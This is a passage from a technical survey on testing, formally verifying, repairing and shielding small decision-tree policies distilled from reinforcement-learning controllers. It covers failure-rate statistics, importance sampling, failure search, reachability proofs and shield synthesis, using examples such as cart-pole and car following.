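The depth-10 tree fails from 12 of 100 million starts, so a designer would need to run 3 / 0.00000012, or 25 million, episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. The simulated cart always responds to an action the same way, so the outcome depends only on the four numbers that describe the start. A region covering 2% of the range of each number would contain 0.02⁴, or 0.00000016, of the possible starts, enough to hold all the failing ones.

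König and colleagues also tested 21 VIPER trees, three at each limit of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 leaves. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For 20 of the trees, the researchers found failing runs among 100 million sampled starts, so at least two of the three trees failed at every limit. They found none for the depth-9 tree, so by the rule of three its failure rate is below 3 in 100 million, although it still lacks a proof.

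Only three of the 21 trees averaged 490 points or more. An episode loses points only by ending in a failure, so 30 ordinary episodes were enough to expose failures in the other 18 trees, though some of those failures may have come after step 200. Return hid failures only in the depth-3 tree, which has at most 8 leaves, and the depth-10 tree, which has at least 11, so hidden failures were not limited to the very smallest trees.

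This experiment can't show that compression caused the failures, because the paper gives no result for the teacher. If the teacher fails from the same starts, the trees may have copied its mistakes. The count of failing trees also doesn't distinguish a tree that fails from half of all starts from one that fails from 12 in 100 million. To find out whether larger trees are safer, we would need a failure rate at each size and the teacher's rate for comparison.

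### A paired test of teacher and trees

The comparison that would settle the matter runs the teacher and trees of several sizes from the same starts:

1. Choose the starts, including many in hazardous states, before seeing how any of the policies perform on them.
2. Run every policy from every start with the same random events, so that the vehicle ahead stops at the same moment for all of them.
3. Record which policies violate the safety requirement from each start.
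4. Repeat this with several trees of each size from separate training runs.

Suppose that 10,000 starts give the following result for one tree:

| | Tree stays safe | Tree fails |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher stays safe | 9,946 | 14 |
| Teacher fails | 2 | 38 |

The tree fails 52 times and the teacher 40 times. Because both policies ran from the same starts, we can ignore the 38 failures they share and look at the 16 starts where only one policy fails. The tree fails in 14 of them. If each policy were equally likely to be the one that fails, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time. If the totals had come from separate sets of starts, the difference between them could easily be chance.

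This calculation is the exact McNemar test. *NeutronGym* (2026), which tests language models on designing scientific instruments, uses the exact version because the usual approximation is unreliable when few pairs differ. It also reports the number of differing pairs, to show how few episodes a result may depend on. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) applies the test to fourteen robot policies, using the same 8,000 pairs of tasks for each. It notes that its error margins do not cover differences between training runs, so step 4 is necessary.

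The 14 new failures show what the tree lost in copying the teacher. If their number falls steadily to zero as the leaf limit rises, the size limit is the likely cause. If they persist in a tree with thousands of leaves, the training method or data is a more likely cause. The 38 shared failures may come from the teacher's mistakes or from starts where no policy could have succeeded.

Published totals often don't show whether a small policy fails in episodes that its teacher survives. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, the tree kept the grid running to the end in 59 of 100 episodes and its teacher did so in 37. The tree may have survived all 37 episodes that its teacher did, or it may have failed in all of them and survived 59 others. In one scenario, the tree and its teacher failed at about the same time as a random forest and a policy that did nothing,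 so the tree's size probably doesn't explain that failure. The study tested only one tree size, so even comparing the two policies episode by episode would not show how size affects safety.

Pairing can also reveal new failures that a better average hides. He et al. compared their improved walking policy with the original in 119,920 matched runs. The new policy succeeded in 681 runs where the old one had failed, but failed in 335 where the old one had succeeded. If a small tree had this record, its designer would need to examine the 335 new failures even though the tree failed less often overall.

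### Starting in hazardous states

The simplest way to reduce the number of test runs is to start each one in an emergency. The tree that never brakes then crashes on the first run. If a better tree completes 300 emergency runs without a crash, its crash rate in emergencies is at most 1%, at 95% confidence. If this kind of emergency occurs on one trip in 2,000, it causes at most one crash in 200,000 trips. Establishing the same limit with ordinary trips would take 600,000 trips without a crash.

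The result applies only if the test emergencies resemble real ones. Starting every run six seconds before a collision would make braking in time too easy. The limit per trip also rises if the tree gets into emergencies more often than the teacher. And the hazard list may be incomplete. The failing cart-pole runs began with the pole nearly upright and the cart near the center, so nobody would have listed those starts as hazards.

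If the designer has a model, they can also use tests in a few states to learn about the others. Pranger and colleagues first check the policy's action in the states where the choice matters most for safety, and fix those actions in the model. They then compute the highest and lowest possible probability of staying safe from every state, with the remaining actions unknown. If even the lowest probability is acceptable, the policy is safe from that state and needs no test there; if even the highest is too low, it is unsafe. For large models, they group similar states and test only some from each group, which can miss a failure in an untested state.

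### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes risky episodes more common in the test and corrects for this afterward. If a start x has probability P(x) in normal use and q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ, with w(x) = P(x) / q(x),

where cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the car's 1,000 test trips contain an emergency:

| Trip | Share in normal use | Share in test | Weight | Crashes |
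|---|---|---|---|---|
| With emergency | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 50 of 500 |
| Without emergency | 0.9995 | 0.5 | 1.999 | 0 of 500 |

The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00005, or one crash in 20,000 trips. Ordinary testing would take about a million trips to produce 50 crashes.

The estimate is correct on average as long as every start that can lead to a failure has some chance of appearing in the test, but a single test can be far off. One crash on a trip without an emergency would have added 1.999 / 1,000, or about 0.002, making the estimate about 40 times as high. The 500 trips without an emergency had no crashes, but the crash rate on such trips could still be 0.6%.

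Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that takes this uncertainty into account. They mix risky starts with ordinary ones, which keeps every weight below a known maximum W. With probability 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

p̂ + √(2V · ln(2/β) / n) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the weighted outcomes. For the car test, W is about 2, and at 95% confidence the limit is 1.7%, over 300 times the estimate. Almost all of it comes from the last term, which allows for failures that the test may have missed. Concentrating on known emergencies therefore gives a good estimate of how often they cause crashes, but it can't replace a large number of ordinary trips as protection against unknown ones.

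Dietrich and colleagues tried the method on a car that has to brake behind another vehicle, where the true failure rate was 0.845%. Their limit approached this value much faster than a standard limit did. The gain was small on a simulated quadrotor, where the true rate was about 1.37%. After a million runs, their limit was 1.38% and the standard limit was 1.43%. Their program had to learn which starting conditions were risky, and it had missed some of the failures. Both systems also fail far more often than one run in 2,000.

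Risky starts are hard to find when the policy rarely fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, proposed learning them from earlier versions of the same policy, which fail more often. They tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Their method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate its failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, while ordinary testing needed 510,000. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid's policy, ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of them after a total of 500,000 episodes, so it could not rank those 36.

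This approach assumes that the earlier versions fail in situations similar to those where the final version fails. A designer could use smaller or less trained trees in the same way, but pruning can create a failure that none of them had. If the test rarely samples the new failure, the estimated failure rate will usually be too low.

Several other problems can make an estimate unreliable:

- A few large weights can dominate. He and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials on a real robot arm and calculated that these were worth only about 12 equally weighted ones.
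- Weights can become extreme in long episodes. If the test changes the probability of random events at every step, the weights multiply, and a factor of 1.1 at each of 500 steps gives a weight of about 5 × 10²⁰. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, reduce this problem by adapting the sampling to the current state.
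- Failures may occur in separate regions. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) shows a method that wastes many samples on the harmless area between two such regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that estimates become less stable in such cases.

### Searching for failures

A designer who only needs to find a failure can have a program search for one. Uesato and colleagues drew a random sample of starts, ran the policy from the one their risk predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the policy failed. For the humanoid, this typically took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, it took five, compared with 1,000. They also tried replaying starts that had caused failures during training. This was often faster than random testing,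 but for one humanoid it found no failures, because the policy had learned to handle those starts while still failing from others.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the simulator added errors to the position that the truck perceived. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. A program that learned to choose harmful errors caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and another that generated more varied errors caused collisions in 3.1%.

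Both programs chose errors meant to cause collisions, so neither percentage is a crash rate for the truck. The program with the higher percentage tended to repeat one pattern, and its errors were much less likely to occur naturally. The other program found nine collisions, and Warner and colleagues classified four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. But on average, the required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so an earlier response might have prevented some of these collisions.

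A sophisticated search is not always better than random testing. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave five search methods and random testing 12 hours each on three tasks. These are the average numbers of distinct failures they found in two of the tasks:

| Method | Two-legged walker | City driving |
|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 291 |
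| Random testing | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 77 |

Random testing did well partly because it could try more starting conditions in the same time. The policies also failed fairly often, in 1.6% of random runs for the walker and 7.2% for the driving task, so these results don't show which method would find a failure as rare as 12 in 100 million. Large failure counts can also be misleading, because in the driving task MDPFuzz found the most failures, but they fell into only two groups of similar behavior, compared with about six for random testing.

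The methods found failures from almost entirely different starts, so a search that finds none may have missed the starts that lead to failure. To exclude impossible tasks, Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, more reliable policy succeeded from the same start. This check also discards real failures that both policies share. If a small tree is checked against its teacher, the count leaves out every failure the tree copied from the teacher.

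Search can also bias the paired test. Suppose the designer searches for 100 starts from which the tree crashes, then runs the teacher from the same starts. The teacher will probably look safer even if both policies fail equally often overall, because the designer searched only for the tree's failures. The comparison should therefore use starts chosen before the search. The designer can use the failures found in the search to repair the tree.

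## Proving a tree safe and repairing it

A test run checks one starting state, while a proof covers all of them, including the 12 in 100 million from which one of the cart-pole trees fails. A verifier does this by tracking whole sets of states. Decision trees suit this method well because each leaf assigns a single action to a whole region of states. The verifier can cut a set of states along the tree's splits, move each piece forward using its leaf's action, and check whether any piece has become unsafe.

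### Two steps by hand

Let each step of the car example last half a second. In one step the gap shrinks by half the closing speed, so a car closing at 20 m/s gets 10 m nearer. Cruising leaves the closing speed unchanged and braking lowers it by 3 m/s. From 20 m/s, the car then needs

½ × (20 + 17 + 14 + 11 + 8 + 5 + 2) = 38.5 m

to stop closing in. The tree we want to check has two leaves and brakes whenever the gap is at most 45 m. That breaks the three-second rule at high speeds, but the requirement here is only that the gap never reaches zero.

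The car starts with a gap of 50 to 54 m and a closing speed of 16 to 20 m/s. These two ranges form a box.

1. Cut: every gap in the box is above 45 m, so the whole box goes to the "cruise" leaf.
2. Move: the smallest new gap is 50 − 10 = 40 m and the largest is 54 − 8 = 46 m. The speeds stay between 16 and 20 m/s.
3. Check: no gap has reached zero, so the first step is safe.

In the second step, the split at 45 m cuts the new box in two. In the nearer part the policy brakes, and the box ends up at 30 to 37 m and 13 to 17 m/s. In the part between 45 and 46 m it cruises, and the box ends up at 35 to 38 m, still at 16 to 20 m/s. This last box includes the case of a car 35 m away and closing at 20 m/s, which is too close to stop. A few steps later the verifier reports a crash.

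That crash can't happen. A car still more than 45 m away after the first step must be closing at less than 18 m/s, because 54 − 18/2 = 45. The box stores separate ranges for gap and speed, so it doesn't record which speeds are possible at which gaps. Tracing the alarm backward also rules out the crash, because a car at 35 m and 20 m/s would have started at 55 m, outside the original box.

This is called over-approximation because each box contains every state the car can reach, plus some that it can't. If no box includes a crash, no real run does either, so a "safe" result is a proof. An "unsafe" result is only a warning, and somebody still has to look for a real run that fails. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) names over-approximation as the main challenge for this kind of analysis, since the sets can become too coarse to show whether the policy is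 safe.

Dividing the start box often helps. Cutting it at 18 m/s and running the verifier on each half separately shows that cars starting below that speed always keep a gap of at least 4.5 m and faster ones at least 1.5 m, so the tree is safe from every start in the box. On cart-pole, König and colleagues similarly divided the starts that led to the first alarm into 16 parts. In 16 of 21 cases, the verifier could then follow every part safely past the step where the alarm had occurred.

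Their verifier can also use zonotopes, symmetric shapes with slanted sides, which preserve relationships between variables such as gap and speed. Zonotopes can be moved forward without error when the dynamics are linear, but the pieces left by a tree's straight cuts can't always be represented exactly. Boxes can be cut exactly but can add error when moved forward. König and colleagues used boxes for cart-pole, where the policy switches actions often, and zonotopes for mountain car, where position and velocity are closely linked.

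### How the work grows

Each step can cut every piece into as many new pieces as the tree has leaves, so a tree with L leaves can produce up to Lᵏ pieces in k steps. Over ten steps, that is up to 1,024 pieces with two leaves and about a billion with eight. More features also add work, because the verifier may have to divide the starting states along each of them. Ten ranges per feature give 100 starting boxes with two features and a million with six.

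The real number is usually far smaller, because a box tends to overlap only a few leaves and the verifier can discard any box that lies inside another with the same action. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) found that the tree's size mattered less than how often the sets straddled one of its boundaries. Some leaves are never reached, and neighboring leaves with the same action need no cut between them.

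Larger trees still take longer to verify. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a state in Pong can change before the tree changes its action. This took just under 3 seconds per state for the VIPER tree with 769 nodes, and 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree with 7,967 nodes, which played equally well. For a neural network, a specialized verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out on a fifth after an hour. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, increasing the depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled the number of leaves and made verification 71% slower. The number of drones had a larger effect. Checking three took 18 minutes, and checking seven took almost four hours.

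A size limit chosen for human readers therefore also makes a tree easier to prove safe, which may matter more for safety than readability does. Readers in the study by Piltaver and colleagues often missed the exception in trees with at most 11 leaves. A finished proof covers every exception that falls within its model and safety requirement.

### VIPER's proofs and a one-node repair

The best-known early proofs for distilled trees come from the 2018 VIPER paper. Bastani and colleagues had no model of the real Atari game, so they built a toy version of Pong in which a ball bounces around a box and the policy moves a paddle along the bottom. The neural teacher earned the maximum score in 50 test games, and VIPER copied it into a 31-node tree with 16 leaves that also earned a perfect score.

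They then wrote the tree and the ball's motion as one logical formula and gave it to a solver. The solver searched for a run in which the ball starts in the upper half of the box and fails to return there within 40 steps. If no such run exists, the ball always comes back and the same argument applies again from there, so the tree never loses, however long the game lasts.

The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The neural teacher did not fail in this case, so the tree had failed to copy some of the teacher's behavior, although Bastani and colleagues could not say whether the teacher failed elsewhere. They examined the run, found a region where the tree's action was clearly poor, and added one node at the top of the tree that gives a safer action there. The solver then proved that the new tree never loses.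 Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

One extra node can restore a lost behavior if the designer knows where to put it. Raising the size limit and retraining doesn't let the designer choose where the new nodes go, and the training method may use the new leaves for common states. A test added at the top of the tree also applies to every other state that satisfies it, so the designer has to run the whole proof again after the repair.

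The cart-pole proof from the same paper was much weaker. It covered ten steps, or 0.2 seconds at the usual step length, and used a linear approximation of the pole's motion. Tests by König and colleagues later showed that a tree can pass a ten-step check and still drop the pole before step 200.

Bastani and colleagues put the whole run into one formula, which becomes difficult over many steps because the formula contains a copy of the policy for each step. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares this method with calculating the reachable states a few steps at a time. The stepwise method is often more practical, but it can raise more false alarms because errors carry over from one calculation to the next.

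### Retraining from counterexamples

In the toy Pong game, people found the repair by hand. VESPA, the method by König and colleagues, automates this by using the verifier's alarms to retrain the tree:

1. Follow the reachable boxes until one of them leaves the safe region.
2. Trace that box back several steps, using the recorded actions, to find where the trouble began.
3. Retrain the tree, starting half of the episodes in these earlier regions and half from normal starts, so that it doesn't forget its ordinary task.
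4. Verify the new tree, keep it if it does at least as well as the old one (on mountain car, only if it does better), and repeat.

Step 2 is necessary because the tree learns nothing useful from a start where no action can prevent the failure. On cart-pole, the program goes back ten steps. Every traced region, however small, then has the same chance of supplying a start, so the tree gets as much practice on rare failures as on common ones.

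König and colleagues compared VESPA with a baseline that retrained and verified in the same way but used only normal starts. They ran each method 48 times on cart-pole, starting from trees of depth 7.

| Cart-pole, averages | Before | VESPA | Normal starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |

VESPA took two rounds of retraining to reach a proof of safety for 85 steps, while the baseline took ten. No run came close to a proof for the full 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 VESPA runs, the verifier ran out of memory before reaching a result, so the retrained trees may be safe for longer than the table shows.

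The drop in return is a safety problem too. Only failure lowers the return in this task, so the repaired trees were failing earlier or more often in ordinary 500-step runs. The median return was still 492, so a minority of badly damaged trees caused most of the drop. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because the retraining episodes ended at step 200 and never penalized later failures. The rule for accepting a new tree also depended only on the number of proved steps. A designer could add a minimum return to that rule, or train over the full period the tree will be in use.

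On mountain car, a tree had to reach the hilltop within 200 steps. None of the original trees could do this from every start, and on average the verifier could prove it for 55.7% of the start regions. Within five rounds, 53 of 60 VESPA runs and 46 of 60 baseline runs ended in a proof for all starts. The average return rose from 84 to 92 with both methods.

Most of this improvement came from retraining and checking again, with or without counterexamples. Both methods succeeded in 42 of the 60 pairs of runs, only VESPA in 11, and only the baseline in four. By the exact McNemar test, a split at least as uneven as 11 to four would happen about 12% of the time if the methods were equally good. The evidence is also weaker because the 60 pairs came from only six separately trained trees. VESPA's early advantage on cart-pole is more convincing. After three rounds, it was ahead in 26 pairs and behind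 in five.

These repairs don't make the tree larger, because retraining changes the existing tests and leaves. König and colleagues also repaired each tree with and without its redundant branches. The pruned trees had fewer nodes to adjust, but on cart-pole they gained 31.9 proved steps, compared with 25.9 for the unpruned trees. That difference is well within the variation between runs. On this evidence, redundant branches are not worth keeping for later repair.

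### Changing only the unsafe regions

Retraining can break behavior that was fine before. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the policy only where the verifier requires it. Its controllers are electronic circuits, but like axis-aligned trees, they divide the states into rectangular cells with one action each.

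When a box becomes unsafe, their program looks for another action that would have kept it safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for a safe continuation that is one step longer. Once it has found a fix for every failure, a solver chooses one action for each cell so that all the fixes hold together and the policy stays close to the original. The program then verifies the result, because each change can lead the system into new states.

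In one test, a car followed another at constant speed. Given only the definition of a collision, the program repaired all five controllers so that they provably never collide. It changed about 13% of the cells, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining with a different method that doesn't use a verifier changed the controllers far more and made none of them safe in every test run.

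In another driving task, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough for a proof of safety. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether those cells had contained real, rare failures or only false alarms.

Such a patch could add many leaves to a small tree. Cutting a rectangle out of the middle of a leaf takes up to two tests per feature, and each test adds a leaf. With two features, 39 isolated cells could add 156 leaves, although neighboring cells with the same new action could share them. In a third task, the program changed 3,309 cells, which is less than 0.001% of the total but far too many to add to a tree meant to be read. A designer with a tight size limit might do better with one test that covers the whole problem, as in toy Pong, and accept some unnecessary caution around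 it.

### Continuous time and unlimited horizons

Most of the checks so far examine the system only when the policy chooses an action, so a drone could leave its safe corridor and return between checks. Schilling and colleagues instead calculate every state the system passes through during a step. Their largest tree had 177 nodes and steered a quadrotor along a corridor. Proving it safe took less than seven minutes. For the neural network it was copied from, earlier researchers had divided the starting states into 16 parts, and each part took between 10 and 59 minutes.

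They also proved a cart-pole tree safe for unlimited time. The tree has only two tests:

- if the pole leans left by more than a small angle, push the cart left;
- otherwise, if the pole is falling left quickly enough, push left, and if not, push right.

The verifier tracked the pole's angle and rotation until a step produced no new combinations of the two. Every later state must lie in a region the verifier has already checked, so the pole never leans more than 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees.

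By contrast, König and colleagues ran out of memory long before step 200 on the same kind of system, but they also required the cart to stay on its track. The two-test tree ignores the cart's position, which the proof for unlimited time does not cover. The tree is also easier to verify because it has three leaves, while a tree of depth 7 can have up to 128. Schilling and colleagues' verifier failed in a first attempt at a harder version of the task, in which the pole starts hanging down.

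Schilling and colleagues prove that whether a tree stays safe for unlimited time is undecidable in general. No program can answer every case correctly, even when the action alone determines how the state changes.

Another way to prove a policy safe for runs of any length is to sort the states into groups by their answers to yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the gap at most 45 m?". A program draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy can take at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. If no chain of arrows leads from the starting states to an unsafe group, no run can reach an unsafe group. A chain that leads to one may be a false alarm, because the arrow into a group and the arrow out of it can depend on different states in that group. If so, the program adds a question that separates those states and tries again.

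*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applies this to policies that combine several trees. In tasks such as stacking blocks and storing airplane parts, verifying these policies was often orders of magnitude faster than verifying their neural teachers. Some proofs took seconds, while the same check on the teacher had not finished after 12 hours. In one robot task, the teacher could drive into a wall, but its tree copies turned away. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training, since nothing had encouraged the copies to behave differently.

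Their policies had up to 30 trees each, which is more than anyone could comfortably read. So a policy can be too large for a reviewer to read but still small enough for a verifier to check. If no readable tree passes verification, a larger policy with a proof may be the safer choice.

These methods can show only whether a violation is possible. In a system where every policy carries some risk, the designer needs to know the probability of a violation. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the grouping method to such systems, but so far only for neural policies.

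### What a proof depends on

A safety proof holds only for the model of the system it uses, and that model can be wrong. The hand calculation assumed that the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. If that vehicle instead slows down, the closing speed might rise by 2 m/s in each of the first two steps. A car that starts at 54 m and 16 m/s is then at 46 m and 18 m/s after one step, so the tree still has it cruise. After the second step, the car is at 37 m and 20 m/s. It needs 38.5 m to avoid a collision, so it crashes, even though the tree had been proved safe from this start.

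The verifier can allow for this by letting the closing speed change by any amount within a set range at each step. That makes the boxes larger, which leads to more cuts and more false alarms. A designer who doesn't know how hard the vehicle ahead can brake has to guess the range, and the proof doesn't cover changes outside it.

Some studies estimate the missing part of the model from data. The drone study checked pairs of drones and estimated from 1,000 simulated runs how the others would behave. Its collision probability of 0.3% is therefore an estimate, not a guaranteed upper limit, as the paper states. In 10,000 simulated episodes with the original neural policies, the figure was 0.2%.

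Even with a perfect model, the calculation may not finish. Most of the systems in these studies have between two and six features. Cart-pole has only four, but König and colleagues still ran out of memory when checking it on an Nvidia data-center processor. The designer can then report how many steps the verifier completed, but those steps may cover very little time. VESPA reached 92.7 steps on cart-pole, which at 0.02 seconds per step is less than two seconds of balancing.

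## Putting the safety rules in a tree of their own

If no tree is both safe and small enough to read, the designer can handle safety separately. One policy is optimized for reward, and a separate component, called a shield, lists the allowed actions in each state and blocks the others. Because safety depends on the shield, the policy can be an unreadable neural network or a tiny tree. Even the one-leaf tree that always cruises would stop crashing, because the shield would make the car brake whenever cruising was not allowed.

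*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) distinguishes two ways to connect a shield to a policy. A pre-shield removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, while a post-shield checks the policy's choice and replaces it if necessary. The one-leaf tree needs a post-shield because it always picks the same action, even when that action is forbidden. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that a policy's tree can be smaller if it doesn't have to record which actions are available, and that a shield often contains this information already.

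### Computing a shield

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, present a tool that computes shields from a model of the system:

1. Divide the states into small cells and keep every cell that doesn't itself violate the safety requirement.
2. Remove each cell in which every action could lead to a removed cell.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more cells drop out.
4. In each remaining cell, allow exactly those actions that can lead only to other remaining cells.

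For the car with half-second time steps, braking lowers the closing speed by 3 m/s per time step. At 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 10 m in the next time step whatever the car does, so step 1 and the first round of step 2 remove all gaps up to 10 m. Further rounds raise this limit to 18.5, 25.5, 31, 35, 37.5 and finally 38.5 m, the distance the car needs to brake until it is no longer closing in, so braking is allowed above 38.5 m. Cruising for one time step uses up another 10 m, so it is allowed only above 48.5 m.

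This shield allows every action that is safe in the model, so it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls such a shield maximally permissive.

### Why its tree tends to be large

Each leaf of a policy's tree gives one action, while each leaf of a shield's tree must list every allowed action. With five actions there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible non-empty lists, and two regions can share a leaf only if their lists are identical.

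The shield also has to reproduce exactly the boundary of where each action is safe. A policy that brakes whenever the gap is at most 48.5 m is safe at every closing speed up to 20 m/s, and it needs only two leaves. The shield can't use this rule, because at 5 m/s cruising is safe at any gap above 6 m. Its tree has to follow the boundary through all the speeds in between, which takes a staircase of leaves if the splits are axis-aligned.

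Brorholt and colleagues shrink their shields by merging neighboring cells that allow the same actions. This reduced the shield for keeping a ball bouncing from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions, the one for a voltage converter from 136,800 to 571, and the one for reaching a destination on time from 40,000 to 60. The merged shields allow exactly the same actions as the originals, but the first two are still far too large to read.

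Better features can help more than merging. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) describes the ball by its mechanical energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so the boundaries between allowed and forbidden actions become much simpler. The study reports these tree sizes:

| System | Nodes with original features | Nodes with new features |
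|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | 4,913 | 544 |
| Bouncing ball | 940 | 49 |
| Cart-pole, pole only | 99 | 32 |

The two shields for each system are not identical. The researchers chose the cell sizes by eye so that the shields looked similar, and part of the reduction may come from coarser cells. But the new features did not make the policies perform worse. The satellite's policy, which had to visit as many targets as possible, scored 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the original shield and 1.50 with the new one. The original shield had wrongly blocked a large area around one obstacle.

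### Explaining the shield in layers

Rieder and colleagues keep the full shield but don't show it to the user all at once. Their explanation has three levels:

1. A top tree sorts every state into one of the four risk categories.
2. For each group of critical or dangerous states, a local tree shows which actions the shield allows.
3. For a blocked action, a third tree shows what could happen if the system took it.

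To build the third tree, a program takes the blocked action once and then always chooses the safest action available. It collects the most probable runs that end in a violation until their combined probability reaches the risk threshold, and merges runs that begin the same way. Suppose the car is 45 m from the vehicle ahead and closing at 20 m/s. The top tree classifies the state as critical, and the local tree allows only braking. If the car cruised for one step, the gap would fall to 35 m, and even if it braked from then on, the gap would shrink to 25, 16.5, 9.5, 4 and 0 m.

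The researchers computed these trees for highway driving and for an aircraft that has to stay near the centerline while taxiing. All tree sizes are in nodes.

| Scenario | Entries in the shield's table | Single tree | Top tree | Local trees, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
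| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

On three lanes with variable speed, someone who asks about one situation reads about 102 nodes instead of 555. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for this scenario, just under 70 nodes for the top tree and an average of 36 for the local trees, but the total is similar. With two lanes and a fixed speed, the layers don't reduce how much the user reads, because the top tree is as large as the single tree and the user may still need a local one. Local trees can also be much larger than their average size, and one on two lanes with variable speed has 81 nodes.

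A safety reviewer has to read all the local trees. In the largest scenario, 12 local trees of average size would have 541 nodes, and the top tree would bring the total to 598, more than the single tree has.

The small sizes also depend on features the researchers designed by hand. For the highway, these include whether another vehicle is alongside and how much distance would remain if the car accelerated. The largest top tree has many nodes for special cases, such as moving into the right lane and braking there before reaching the next vehicle. Rieder and colleagues say a feature for these cases would shrink the tree drastically but require more detailed knowledge of the task. They leave finding such features automatically to future work.

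### Choosing one safe action per state

A designer can also use the freedom that a shield leaves. If several actions are safe in a state, the tree needs to keep only one of them, and the designer can choose it so that neighboring regions merge. Suppose a shield allows these actions:

| Gap | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 m | brake |
| 20 to 40 m | brake, ease off |
| 40 to 60 m | brake, ease off, cruise |
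| Above 60 m | brake, ease off, cruise, speed up |

Listing everything takes four leaves. Two are enough if the car brakes at distances up to 40 m and cruises beyond that. One is enough if the car always brakes, which is safe but useless.

dtControl, the tool by Ashok and colleagues, can make this choice while it builds the tree. At each node, it counts how many states allow each action and assigns every state its most widely allowed one. It then looks for the best split and counts again on each side. In the example, every state allows braking, so the tool would return the single leaf.

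The next table shows the number of leaves for each of seven controllers with axis-aligned splits. For comparison, the last column gives the result of choosing a safe action at random in each state.

| Controller | All safe actions | dtControl's choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 494 | 2 | 191,369 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 8,649 | 4 | 21,078 |
| Voltage converter | 136 | 5 | 162,778 |
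| Cart-pole | 127 | 6 | 266 |
| Road traffic | 6,287 | 98 | unfinished |
| Helicopter | 3,174 | 115 | 227,294 |
| Truck with trailer | 169,195 | 21,598 | unfinished |

So keeping one action per state shrinks the tree only if neighboring states get the same action. Random choices break up regions where every state had the same list of allowed actions, which makes the trees larger than the full shield's. Even with good choices, the truck's tree is far too large to read. The method can't help if the original controller has only one action per state, as the aircraft controller does.

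*dtControl 2.0* improves the method by choosing the split before the action. In its example, six states are arranged in two columns of three. All the states on the left allow action a, all those on the right allow b, and the upper two in each column also allow c. The older version first assigns c to the four states that allow it, because c is the most common action, and then needs two splits. The newer version needs only one split, between the columns, because the states in each column have an action in common. The change reduced the helicopter's tree from 221 nodes to 123 and the truck's from 42,561 to 31,499.

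The two-leaf cruise controller has the same flaw as the car that always brakes. It slows to its minimum speed and does not follow the vehicle ahead. In *SOS*, Ashok and colleagues instead chose the safe actions that kept the following distance short, which turned a list of 5,931,154 entries into a tree with 2,713 nodes.

Removing some of the safe actions before this choice lengthened the following distance, but such restrictions don't always reduce performance. In a two-room heating task, a mild restriction cut the tree from 543 nodes to 497 and lowered the cost by 5%. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the optimizer found a better policy because it had fewer options to search. The strongest restriction cut the tree to 77 nodes but raised the cost by 57%.

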